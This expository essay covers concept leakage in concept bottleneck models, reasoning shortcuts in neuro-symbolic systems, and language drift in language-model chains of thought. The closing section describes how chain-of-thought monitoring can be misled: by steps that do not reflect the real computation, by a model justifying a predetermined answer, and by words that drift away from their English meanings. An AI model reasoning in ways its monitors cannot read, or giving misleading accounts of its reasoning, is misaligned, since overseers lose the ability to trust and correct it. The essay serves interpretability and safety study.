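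In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage in sequential training too. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true value of both concepts was now "no" for every image, so a model predicting from the concepts alone should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

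The producer gives every image a score close to zero, but the exact score depends on how far the image is from the boundary the producer has learned between 4s and everything else. That distance correlates with the main way in which the images differ from one another (−0.72 for the "4" score). A classifier using only that main difference can tell odd from even 86% of the time.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a simpler case with four clusters of points. Two lie below the concept's boundary and two above it, with one near and one far on each side. From bottom to top, the answers are 0, 1, 0 and 1. A point's side of the boundary gives no information about its answer, but its side and distance together almost determine the answer. Readers using the scores were right 85.6% of the time. When Lockhart and colleagues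 rounded each score to 0 or 1, this fell to 49.5%.

Rounding also discards uncertainty about the concept, which a score is supposed to express. A low "striped wing" score, for example, may only mean that the bird is half hidden. Lockhart and colleagues ran the producer many times, switching off random units each time, and averaged the rounded scores. In a data set where uncertainty about the concept was itself a clue to the answer, this raised accuracy from 51.9% with plain rounding to 95.2%, while accuracy on the four clusters stayed near 50%. At least in small artificial cases, this method can preserve the uncertainty and remove most of the leakage.

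Leaving out a concept that the task needs makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three unrelated quantities and trained a model to say whether at least two of them were positive. The model was trained jointly, with named scores for only the first two quantities. Success was the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor given only the true signs of the first two quantities reaches 0.875, because those signs differ in half the cases and it can't rank those cases against each other. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, which was possible only because it put information about the third quantity into the scores named after the other two. Either score alone could predict the third sign at about 0.75.

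Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model an extra, unnamed score for whatever was missing, but it didn't reliably take up the third quantity, and the named scores remained mixed. They also tried removing correlations between concepts, which didn't work either. Two scores can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, as a number and its square do when each value of the number is as likely as its negative.

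They doubted that rounding would eliminate leakage completely, since even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images. But Lockhart and colleagues attributed leakage entirely to unrounded scores. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Ten yes-or-no values can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of image, so they may reveal a lot about the answer even if every value is correct. This can count as leakage if the term means information beyond what a person expects the concepts to reveal, but not if it means information beyond what their true values reveal.

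### Measuring leakage

The measures proposed in 2025 take the true values as the baseline. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information the scores give about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c is the list of true concepts, ĉ is the list of scores and H is the entropy from the wind example. Suppose that a quarter of the birds are A, a quarter are B and half are a plain-winged species C, which always scores 0.1. Knowing whether a bird has stripes settles the species for half the birds and leaves one bit of doubt for the other half, so H(y | c) is 0.5 bits. The score removes that doubt, so H(y | ĉ, c) is zero and the leakage is 0.5 bits. Rounding the scores at 0.5 would reduce the leakage to zero.

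Nobody knows these entropies exactly for real scores, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them by training two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts and the scores together. Each entropy estimate is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the right answer. The researchers tested this method on artificial data with 30 levels of leakage. The leakage estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, but how steadily depended on the type of classifier. Some estimates were negative, which true leakage can't be, so a small value from this method is weak evidence of how much leakage there is. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, leakage fell as λ rose, as the calculation for species A and B would suggest.

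Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compare the accuracy of answers from the scores with that of answers from the true concepts. They sort the k concepts by how strongly each true concept correlates with the answer, weakest first. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on up to all k, they train one simple classifier on the scores and another on the true values. The gap at each step is the first classifier's F1 minus the second's, where F1 is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts both false alarms and misses. Then

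LEAK = (sum of the positive gaps) / (k × Z)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 from the true concepts. If the true concepts give 0.6 at every step and the scores give 0.8, LEAK is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5, which means that the scores close half of the distance to perfect answers. Starting with the weakest concepts makes leakage easier to see, because their true values should be of little use.

For standard concept bottleneck models trained on human tags, LEAK was 0.10 on the bird photographs, 0.18 on computer-generated pictures of simple objects and 0.41 on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. Much of the leakage in the celebrity model came from a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald". Debole and colleagues also trained models on tags from vision-language models, which are AI systems that can detect whether a described feature appears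 in a picture. The results varied widely. On the celebrity photographs, one such model had an answer F1 of 0.95 and a LEAK of 0.99, so it predicted gender well, but mostly not in the way its concept names suggest.

A low LEAK doesn't show that the scores measure the concepts they're named after. One model had a LEAK of only 0.06 on the computer-generated pictures, but its scores predicted the concepts poorly and its answers were close to random. The measure can also miss leakage if a score gains information about the species while losing information about its own concept, since the gain and the loss may cancel out. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this by giving both classifiers the true concepts.

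*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) examines recent models in which the producer's last step and the reader are both linear, meaning that they only multiply numbers by weights and add them up. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. If the first multiplies the image's features by a table of weights W₁ and the second multiplies the result by W₂, the answer depends only on the product W₂W₁. With enough concepts, the second step can undo whatever the first did, and the model becomes an ordinary classifier.

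Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on a set of everyday images stayed above 85%. This goes further than McDermott's renaming of UNDERSTAND as G0034, because these programs compute the target scores from the names, so changing a name also changes the numbers. The reader worked with either set of numbers. To make the choice of concepts affect the result, Tapli and colleagues add a simple non-linear step to the producer.

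### Whether leakage is a defect

Most researchers have treated leakage as a fault to remove. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard design never prevented leakage, because a score trained to predict a concept can still encode other things. They add a penalty for any information in a score beyond what its concept requires. In the bird example, this would push the scores for A and B closer together, and correcting an A's score to 1.0 would no longer make the model classify it as a B.

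The model would then have no way to tell A from B, because "striped wing" is its only concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) bases its case for leakage on this problem. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, since tagging is expensive and nobody can think of everything a task will need. A model without leakage can be no more accurate than its concepts allow, and most users won't accept a large loss of accuracy for a clearer explanation.

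The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model, which had very little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A *hybrid* model, whose reader also received 500 unlabelled activations, identified 73.3%. The hybrid's scores predicted their concepts about as well as the independent model's did, and its answers improved when the experimenter corrected the scores.

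To find out whether the hybrid's reader used the concepts in the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights behind each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 between two models that differed only in their random starting weights. That is surprisingly close, given that the hybrid could use 522 activations. However, this overlap doesn't show that the concepts explain most of what the hybrid does, because five hundred small weights can add up to a large effect, and the extra 26 points of accuracy must have come from something other than the true values of the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but argues that they are still useful.

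The hybrid only behaved this well after special training. Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty, L_int, for wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values. Without it, some leaky models hardly improved at all when the experimenter corrected their concepts, and the average overlap in the five largest weights fell to 2.01. So the defence covers leakage under certain conditions, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls *benign leakage*. There are two:

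- *Sufficiency*: the part of the state that a correction leaves alone holds whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts. In symbols, I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c), where r is that part of the state.
- *Localisation*: the part that a correction changes holds what the concept itself contributes to the answer. Given the rest of the state, it should tell the reader about as much as the true concept would tell someone who already knew the other true concepts.

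The "striped wing" score fails the first condition because it is a single number, so correcting it erases the difference between A and B. If the species information were in a second, unlabelled number, a person could set the stripes to 1.0 and the model could still identify the bird. Much of the dispute is therefore about where the model stores the extra information. Almudévar and colleagues object to storing it inside a named score, and Espinosa Zarlenga's best results come from a model that has 500 other places to store it.

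### Correcting some concepts and not others

L_int tests a model with every concept corrected, but few people will check every concept in a picture. In a later paper, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied what happens when a person corrects only some of them. They call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the model's average loss on its answers.

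They first proved that the two conditions for benign leakage don't rule out harm from correcting a concept. In their construction, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired, yet replacing the predicted concept with the true one can raise the loss by any amount. This is possible only because they use squared error, which has no upper limit. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are, but it shows that checking the two conditions isn't enough to certify a model as safe to correct.

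This is because both conditions describe the information in the state, whereas harm also depends on how the reader responds to a combination it wasn't trained on. Suppose a hybrid model usually misses the stripes on species D because D folds its wings, and an unlabelled activation marks pale birds. The reader has learned to classify pale birds as D when the stripe score is low and as E when it is high. If a person correctly sets the stripe score of a D to 1, the model predicts E. Correcting the beak and legs as well might restore the prediction to D, if L_int has trained the reader to recognise D when every concept is correct, but stopping after the first correction leaves the model worse off.

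This pattern was common in the experiments. Verghese and colleagues made 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In models trained without L_int, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, as intended. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss still rose above its starting value at some point.

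They then added a second penalty, L_mono, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

The program samples sets of corrections of different sizes during training, so the reader also learns from partly corrected scores. This cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst rise from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions.

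These rises are small, and even the slightest one makes an order count as harmful. The orders were also random, whereas an expert would probably start with the concepts that looked most wrong or mattered most. The figures therefore don't show that nine in ten real corrections would do harm, but they do undermine the assumption that accurate corrections can only help. Even with both penalties, accurate corrections did harm at some point in about half the orders. Harm was also more common when the list of concepts left out more of the information needed for the task, the situation where Espinosa Zarlenga recommends allowing leakage.

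On this evidence, leakage is acceptable if the user wants accurate answers and a partial explanation, provided the extra information is outside the named scores. It is a defect if the user relies on the concepts for a full explanation, or assumes without testing that correcting a few of them is safe.

### A true label on a larger code

In the original bird model's code, 0.7 means "striped, species A" and 0.9 means "striped, species B". Both scores are right about the stripes and the species. The code has gained finer distinctions within the range labeled "striped", but the intended scheme still works for anyone who reads the score at a threshold of 0.5. A new code would have replaced that scheme if, for example, "striped wing" and "hooked beak" had exchanged meanings.

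Wrong answers appear when someone edits the state rather than just reading it. If a person sets the "striped" score for an image of species A to 1.0, the edit is correct under the intended scheme, where every number near 1 means "striped". But the reader treats 1.0 as a sign of species B, so the edit causes an error. An interpreter can check for this without knowing what the extra information is, by giving the reader 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in turn with everything else fixed. If the answer changes sharply across these values, which should all mean "striped", the label is incomplete.

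The training determines whether the species is part of what the score means or only something the reader has found a use for. Joint training kept the gap between 0.7 and 0.9 because it improved the answers, so on a view like Millikan's, indicating the species is one of the score's functions. In the digit model, the producer finished training before the reader began, and its near-zero scores differed only because some images lay further from a boundary. The reader used those differences, but the producer's training had not selected for them.

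## Systems that reason correctly with exchanged symbols

In the bird classifiers, the "striped wing" score still indicated stripes after leakage had added information about the species. A symbol can also lose its named meaning altogether while the system keeps giving correct answers. Researchers have found this in *neuro-symbolic predictors*, which combine a neural network with logical rules that people write in advance. The network (the producer) turns an image into named symbols, such as "red light", and the rules (the reader) derive the answer from them. The rules stay fixed during training, whereas the reader in a concept bottleneck model learns.

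Fixed rules can guarantee, for example, that every answer complies with traffic law. People can also trace an answer back to its symbols, or combine the trained network with a different set of rules. Tracing and reuse work only if the symbols mean what their names suggest. In an ordinary logic program they do, because the programmer decides what each symbol stands for. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) think people therefore tend to expect a trained network's symbols to match their names too. But tagging every image with its concepts is expensive, so developers usually train these systems on images and answers alone.

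DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, shows why that may not be enough. For an image x, its network gives a probability p(c | x) to each combination of symbols c. The probability of an answer y is then

p(y | x) = the sum of p(c | x) over every c from which the rules derive y

Training raises the total probability of the symbol combinations that lead to the right answer. If several combinations lead to that answer, the total is the same whichever of them gets the probability, so nothing in the training favours the intended one.

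### Red lights and pedestrians

The standard example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". Suppose the network outputs the symbol "pedestrian" for a red light and "red light" for a pedestrian. The car still stops when it should, because the rule treats the two symbols alike. More driving data wouldn't reveal the exchange, even if it covered every combination of lights and pedestrians.

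Now suppose an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, whose rules let it pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian.

| Scene | Symbols the network sets | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | Right decision for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | None | Goes | Goes | Go |
| Red light only | "Pedestrian" | Stops | Stops | Go |
| Pedestrian only | "Red light" | Stops | Goes | Stop |
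| Both | Both | Stops | Stops | Stop |

This is a changed code in the car but a misreading in the ambulance. The exchange can also mislead an engineer who looks up why the car stopped. If it stopped for a pedestrian, the record will show a red light.

Researchers call such an arrangement a *reasoning shortcut*. Let g be the true concepts in a scene, α(g) the symbols the network produces for them, and β(c) the answer the rules derive from symbols c. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the intended scheme for at least one g, and yet

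β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The name is slightly misleading, because the rules reason correctly from whatever symbols they receive.

### Six codes for two sums

In a small addition task, one can list every code that fits the training data. A network reads images of handwritten digits one at a time and gives each a symbol from 0 to 9, and a rule adds the symbols for two images. The training data contain only pairs of images of 2 and 3, labeled with the sum 5, and pairs of images of 2 and 4, labeled with the sum 6.

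If the network gives the image of 2 the symbol t, it must give the image of 3 the symbol 5 − t and the image of 4 the symbol 6 − t. No symbol is below 0, so t can be anything from 0 to 5. The table shows the results each of the six codes gives for the two training sums and for three calculations that weren't in training.

| t | Symbols for the images of 2, 3 and 4 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 2 × 3 | 2 × 4 |
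|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5, 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 (intended) | 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5, 0, 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Adding one more training example, in which two images of 2 sum to 4, leaves only the intended code, because 2t = 4 has one solution.

The network that learned t = 1 is never wrong on the sums it trained on. If an engineer connects it to a rule that multiplies, the product of the images of 2 and 3 comes out as 4 instead of 6, although the network and the symbols it gives the images have not changed. How often the code is wrong therefore depends on which rule uses it. It also depends on the inputs, since even the original adding rule gives 9 instead of 7 for the images of 3 and 4, a pair that was not in the training data.

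An engineer could train the network on sums and products together. The product of 2 and 3 leaves only the codes t = 2 and t = 3, and the product of 2 and 4 leaves only t = 2 and t = 4, so only the intended code, t = 2, fits both. This doesn't work for every choice of pairs. With the pairs 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, a network that exchanges 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the numbers. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues uses these pairs as an example and wrongly claims that sums and products together leave only the intended code.

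### What determines the number of shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved a general formula for this kind of count. Leaving out the intended scheme itself, the number of shortcuts is

(the number of α in A with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

where A is the set of codes the network is able to learn. The formula assumes that an image fully determines its concepts and that the concepts fully determine the answer. It counts only codes that always give the same symbols for the same concepts.

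Suppose the training data covers every combination of concepts and the network can learn any code at all. If M combinations lead to the same answer, the network can give each of them the symbols of any of the M, which makes M^M possibilities for that answer. With two yes-or-no concepts, the rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | Combinations behind each answer | Codes that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
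| Stop if either concept is present | 3 and 1 | 3³ × 1¹ = 27 | 26 |
| Say whether the two concepts differ | 2 and 2 | 2² × 2² = 16 | 15 |
| Give each combination its own answer | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

The exchange of red lights and pedestrians is one of the 26 in the first row. Another sets "red light" for either hazard and never sets "pedestrian".

Restricting what the network can learn also reduces the number of shortcuts. Suppose it must set "pedestrian" using only the part of the image where pedestrians appear, and "red light" using only the part with the traffic lights. It must then set neither symbol when the road is clear, so it can stop the car for a lone pedestrian only by setting "pedestrian", and all 26 shortcuts disappear. Researchers call this separation *disentanglement*. It is easy to arrange for two digits in separate images but much harder for a street scene, where something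 first has to find the pedestrians and the lights.

Separation doesn't always remove every shortcut. If the task is to say whether two binary digits differ, a network that processes each digit separately can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still always be right.

A network can also spread its probability over several codes, for example by giving "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of one half each when shown a pedestrian. In systems like DeepProbLog, every such mixture that fits the answers is a blend of codes drawn from the intended one and those the formula counts. If the formula gives zero, a network with perfect answers must have learned the intended code.

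### Symmetries of the rules

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) explain many shortcuts by symmetries of the rules. They treat the training examples as constraints, like the clues of a puzzle, and ask whether only one solution satisfies them. Most of their analysis assumes that the code is one-to-one, so that every symbol stands for exactly one thing.

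Their opening example uses images of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the constraints that the images of 0 and 3 sum to 3 and that the images of 1 and 2 do too. Eight one-to-one codes satisfy these constraints (2 × 2 × 2), because the symbols within each pair can change places, and so can the two pairs.

A simple test for shortcuts is to exchange two symbols in the intended code and check the constraints again. If they all still hold, there is a shortcut. But Takemura and colleagues show that a system can have shortcuts even when every such exchange breaks a constraint. Suppose there are three images, and each stands for one more than the image before it, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two symbols breaks a constraint, but moving all three symbols one place along satisfies them all. This is the same kind of shift as in the wind device.

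The kind of symmetry affects how much help an interpreter needs. In the shifted example, finding out what one symbol stands for settles the other two. In the example with two pairs, learning that the image of 0 has the symbol 0 cuts the eight codes to two, because the image of 3 must then have the symbol 3. The symbols for 1 and 2 could still be swapped, so the interpreter also has to learn which symbol one of those two images has.

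Takemura and colleagues prove that checking a set of constraints for shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no quick method is known that works for every set, and computer scientists think none exists. Their program took less than a second on each of eight standard benchmarks, although it stopped counting at 10,000. One benchmark contains the two sums from the table above but allows only the symbols 0 to 4, so t can be 2, 3 or 4. It also has sums that fix the symbols for 0 and 1. The code with t = 3 then uses 3 twice, and the code with t = 4 uses 1 twice, so only the intended code, with t = 2, is one-to-one.

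Two other visual-logic benchmarks had 5,759 and 3,455 one-to-one shortcuts, and a driving benchmark had at least 10,000. For these, Takemura and colleagues wrote two to eight training examples themselves, so the complete training data might rule out many of the shortcuts. However, counting only one-to-one codes can make a task look safer than it is, because ordinary training doesn't stop a network from using one symbol for two things.

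### How often networks learn them

A network won't necessarily learn a shortcut just because one exists. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system to find out how often networks learn shortcuts. The first was DeepProbLog. The second, Semantic Loss, lets a network give its own answer and penalises it when its symbols and answer break the rules. The third, Logic Tensor Networks, replaces true and false with degrees of truth.

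They began with two tasks, adding two handwritten digits and telling whether three binary digits contain an odd number of 1s. The training data for both tasks covered every combination. For each kind of system, they collected 30 models with nearly perfect answers. On the binary digits, all of the models had learned a shortcut. On addition, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks models had learned one.

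When the models had to handle each digit separately, the share fell to zero in both tasks. The theory predicts this if the network applies the same code to every digit. In the addition task, the training data includes each digit added to itself, and if 7 plus 7 must make 14, the symbol for 7 can only mean 7. In the other task, the only alternative code exchanges 0 and 1, and exchanging them in all three places turns an odd number of 1s into an even number.

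Incomplete data brings the shortcuts back, even in separated models. In another experiment, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. An even pair and an odd pair can have the same sum, as 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 do, and Marconato and colleagues chose the pairs so that a network could exchange even digits for odd ones throughout. The answers scored an F1 of 85 to 99 out of 100, depending on the kind of system, but the digits scored only 0.1 to 0.3.

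Guessing would have scored about 10. As with the shifted wind device, a score this far below chance points to a regular code.

### Recovering the code from named examples

Suppose an interpreter has a network trained on the two sums and doesn't know which of the six codes it learned. The interpreter tags ten images each of 2, 3 and 4, runs them through the network and counts the symbols. The result is a *confusion matrix*, with a row for each true digit and a column for each symbol. In this invented example, the network makes a few ordinary mistakes as well:

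| True digit | Symbol 1 | Symbol 4 | Symbol 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

By the original labels, the network is wrong about all 30 images. The interpreter looks for the one-to-one relabelling that makes as many images as possible correct. The best one here is 1 for "two", 4 for "three" and 5 for "four", which gets 9 + 8 + 9 = 26 images right. The other four are errors even under the network's own code. With three symbols there are only six relabellings to compare. With ten there are 3,628,800, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best one without trying them all.

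The interpreter should then keep the relabelling fixed and test it on tagged images not used to choose it. This is essential when there are few examples. If the interpreter tags one image of each of ten digits and the network happens to give them ten different symbols, some relabelling will make all ten correct, even if the network picked the symbols at random. If it did pick them at random, that relabelling would be right on only about one in ten new images. If the relabelling above is right on roughly 87% of new images, the interpreter has good evidence that it has recovered the code.

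Knowing the rules reduces the number of examples an interpreter needs. If the interpreter knows that the network gets both training sums right, learning that images of 2 have the symbol 1 is enough to work out the symbols for 3 and 4. Takemura and colleagues show that identifying the right code among k + 1 possibilities takes at least logᵣ(k + 1) named examples, where r is the number of symbols. For their eight codes with four symbols, this minimum is 1.5, so at least two examples are needed, and two are enough.

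Once the interpreter has the relabelling, an engineer can use it to translate the symbols before they reach the multiplying rule, which then gives 6 for the images of 2 and 3. The adding rule also works with the translated symbols and now gets 3 + 4 right. Unlike the shifted reader in the wind device, these rules have always followed the intended scheme, so restoring it can only help.

Relabelling fails if two things share a symbol. With t = 3, the network gives images of both 2 and 4 the symbol 3, and images of 3 the symbol 2. The sums are still right, but whichever digit the interpreter assigns to the symbol 3, images of the other digit will be misread. With equal numbers of each digit, the best relabelling is right for two-thirds of the images. The symbols carry about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to tell three equally likely digits apart, and no relabelling can recover the rest.

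The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a measure of this problem called *concept collapse*, which is 1 minus the share of available symbols that the network ever uses. If the network has five symbols for five digits but uses only four, the collapse is 0.2. A perfect exchange of symbols has a collapse of zero, so the measure can show that relabelling will fail but not that the labels are correct.

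An interpreter may also need to look for a concept under another concept's name. In the car, the "red light" symbol would hardly correlate with real red lights but would match pedestrians perfectly. In other shortcuts, each symbol can depend on several concepts at once. The interpreter then has to tabulate whole combinations of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations.

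### What prevents shortcuts, and what only warns of them

The best experimental results come from training on several tasks. Marconato and colleagues trained separated models on three pairs of digits. In all three kinds of system, the F1 score for the digits was zero when the models learned only addition, between 38 and 78 when they learned only multiplication, and at least 98 when they learned both. The experiment was small, though, and arithmetic makes it unusually easy to find a second task that needs the same concepts. An engineer working on street scenes would have to invent a second task and collect answers for it.

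Tagging some of the concepts is a more obvious remedy, but it was less reliable in the experiment with even and odd digits. The table gives F1 scores for the digits, out of 100. "Even use" is a penalty that encourages the network to use all its symbols about equally often. "Reconstruction" is a penalty for when a second network can't redraw the image from the symbols and a description of the handwriting style.

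| Added to the training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Some tagged digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Even use | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Tagged digits and even use | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

For two of the systems, the tagged digits had almost no effect until Marconato and colleagues combined them with the penalty for uneven use. The low scores for reconstruction are less informative. Reconstruction discourages a network from using one symbol for two digits, but a network that exchanges all the digits can still redraw them well and score zero under the old labels. An interpreter might have been able to relabel those networks. According to the 2026 overview, the symbols can be renamed afterwards if collapse is prevented.

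On real driving scenes, tagging the concepts made DeepProbLog much better at recognizing them but slightly worse at choosing actions. The task was to choose among four actions using 21 yes-or-no concepts. Trained on actions alone, DeepProbLog had an F1 of 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. With tagged concepts, the figures were 68.2 and 60.5. A network that learned the concepts only from tags reached 60.3 for concepts, so shortcuts probably explain most of the gap between 39 and 60, and difficult images or poor tags most of the gap between 60 and 100. Some tags were certainly poor, because many scenes where the right action was to turn left had the relevant concepts marked as absent.

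Takemura and colleagues give some idea of how much tagging a driving task may need. Their program removes shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one symbol at a time, and in their simplified version of the same benchmark it had to fix all 21 symbols. A flexible network can also learn the right symbols for tagged combinations of concepts and use a shortcut for the others, so in the worst case people would have to tag every combination.

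*Prototypes* make a small number of tags more effective. For each concept, the system averages the network's activations on a few tagged images, then assigns a new image to the concept whose average is closest to the image's activations. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that one tagged example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as complete tagging if images of different concepts form separate clusters in the activations. The overview lists prototypes as successful on digits and two visual-logic benchmarks, but not on the driving scenes, where concepts are harder to separate.

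If a shortcut can't be ruled out, the system can at least express uncertainty about the symbols the shortcut affects. Ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors are usually very confident even when their symbols are exchanged, but simply lowering that confidence can make the answers worse. Suppose a car detects a lone pedestrian and gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of one half each. If it treats the two as independent, it calculates a 25% chance that neither is present and gives "go" that probability.

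The *bears* method avoids this by training several networks, usually five to ten, with a penalty that pushes them towards different codes. One network might label the pedestrian as a red light while another labels it as a pedestrian, but both output the decision to stop. Averaging over the networks therefore leaves the symbols uncertain but not the decision. The networks all agree about green lights, which no shortcut affects. In the experiments that the overview describes, *bears* gave a better indication of which concepts were affected than other methods of estimating uncertainty did. The networks may all have learned the same shortcut, so their agreement doesn't prove that a symbol is right, but people can use disagreement to decide which concepts to tag first. Choosing tags this way corrected the concepts with fewer tags than choosing them by a single network's confidence.

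## Language models whose written reasoning departs from ordinary English

A neuro-symbolic predictor has a short list of symbols, which its designer named. A language model that reasons in writing uses thousands of words, and people assume that those words have their ordinary English meanings. This assumption can also become false while the model keeps giving correct answers.

Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model is therefore both the producer and the reader of its steps. If it writes that a discount is $30, it can subtract 30 from the price a line later.

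People and monitoring programs interpret a model's written reasoning by reading it as ordinary English. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists this kind of monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so its words start out corresponding to roughly the same things as theirs, without anyone having to attach the labels by hand.

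A chain of thought can mislead a monitor even if every word keeps its usual meaning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that writing out steps improves a model's answers, but the steps may not explain how it reached them. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) list several such failures in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, including a model that works backwards from a predetermined answer to a plausible explanation. Changes in what the words mean are a separate problem, which researchers call *language drift*.

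### Why rewarding correct answers leaves the wording free

Developers improve reasoning models largely through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes everything the model wrote in its successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the correct answer, the expected reward is

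π(y | x) = the sum of π(z | x) × π(y | x, z) over every possible z

where π stands for the model's probabilities. Here π(z | x) describes the producer and π(y | x, z) the reader. DeepProbLog maximises a similar sum, and the weakness is the same. If the model is right 90% of the time after a plain English solution and 90% of the time after a garbled one, its expected reward is 0.9 however often it writes each.

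A language model has even more freedom than the self-driving car that exchanged "red light" and "pedestrian", because the part that reads the written reasoning learns along with the part that writes it, rather than staying fixed. Any two words could swap meanings if the later reasoning steps changed to match.

At the start of training, English is partly protected because the model has learned to continue from English and usually goes wrong after a garbled step. A comment on 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025) quotes Meta's developers on CWM, their code-writing model. They reported that gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but that it could increase later, when some successful attempts happened to contain it.

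Researchers had already seen words change meaning in agents trained to communicate. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, describe a 2020 study in which Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman trained language models to play referential games and observed word meanings shifting. In these games, a speaker describes a target and a listener has to pick it out, and both do well if the listener is right. If the speaker starts to say "cat" for dogs and the listener learns to pick dogs on hearing "cat", they still do well. In 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel found that simple agents with no language invented one from abstract symbols when their goals required it. The agents in both studies had to communicate with each other, whereas a reasoning model's writing only has to be understood by the model itself.

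### Drift as a distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the distance between what a model writes and what people would write in reply to the same question. Let P be the probability that a person would write reasoning z and answer y. Then

LD(π) = the average over questions x of D(P ‖ π)

D(P ‖ π) = the sum of P(z, y | x) × ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)] over every z and y

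D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is zero if the model writes everything as often as people do, and large if the model hardly ever writes things that people often write. Sullivan and Koller treat P as fixed but unknown.

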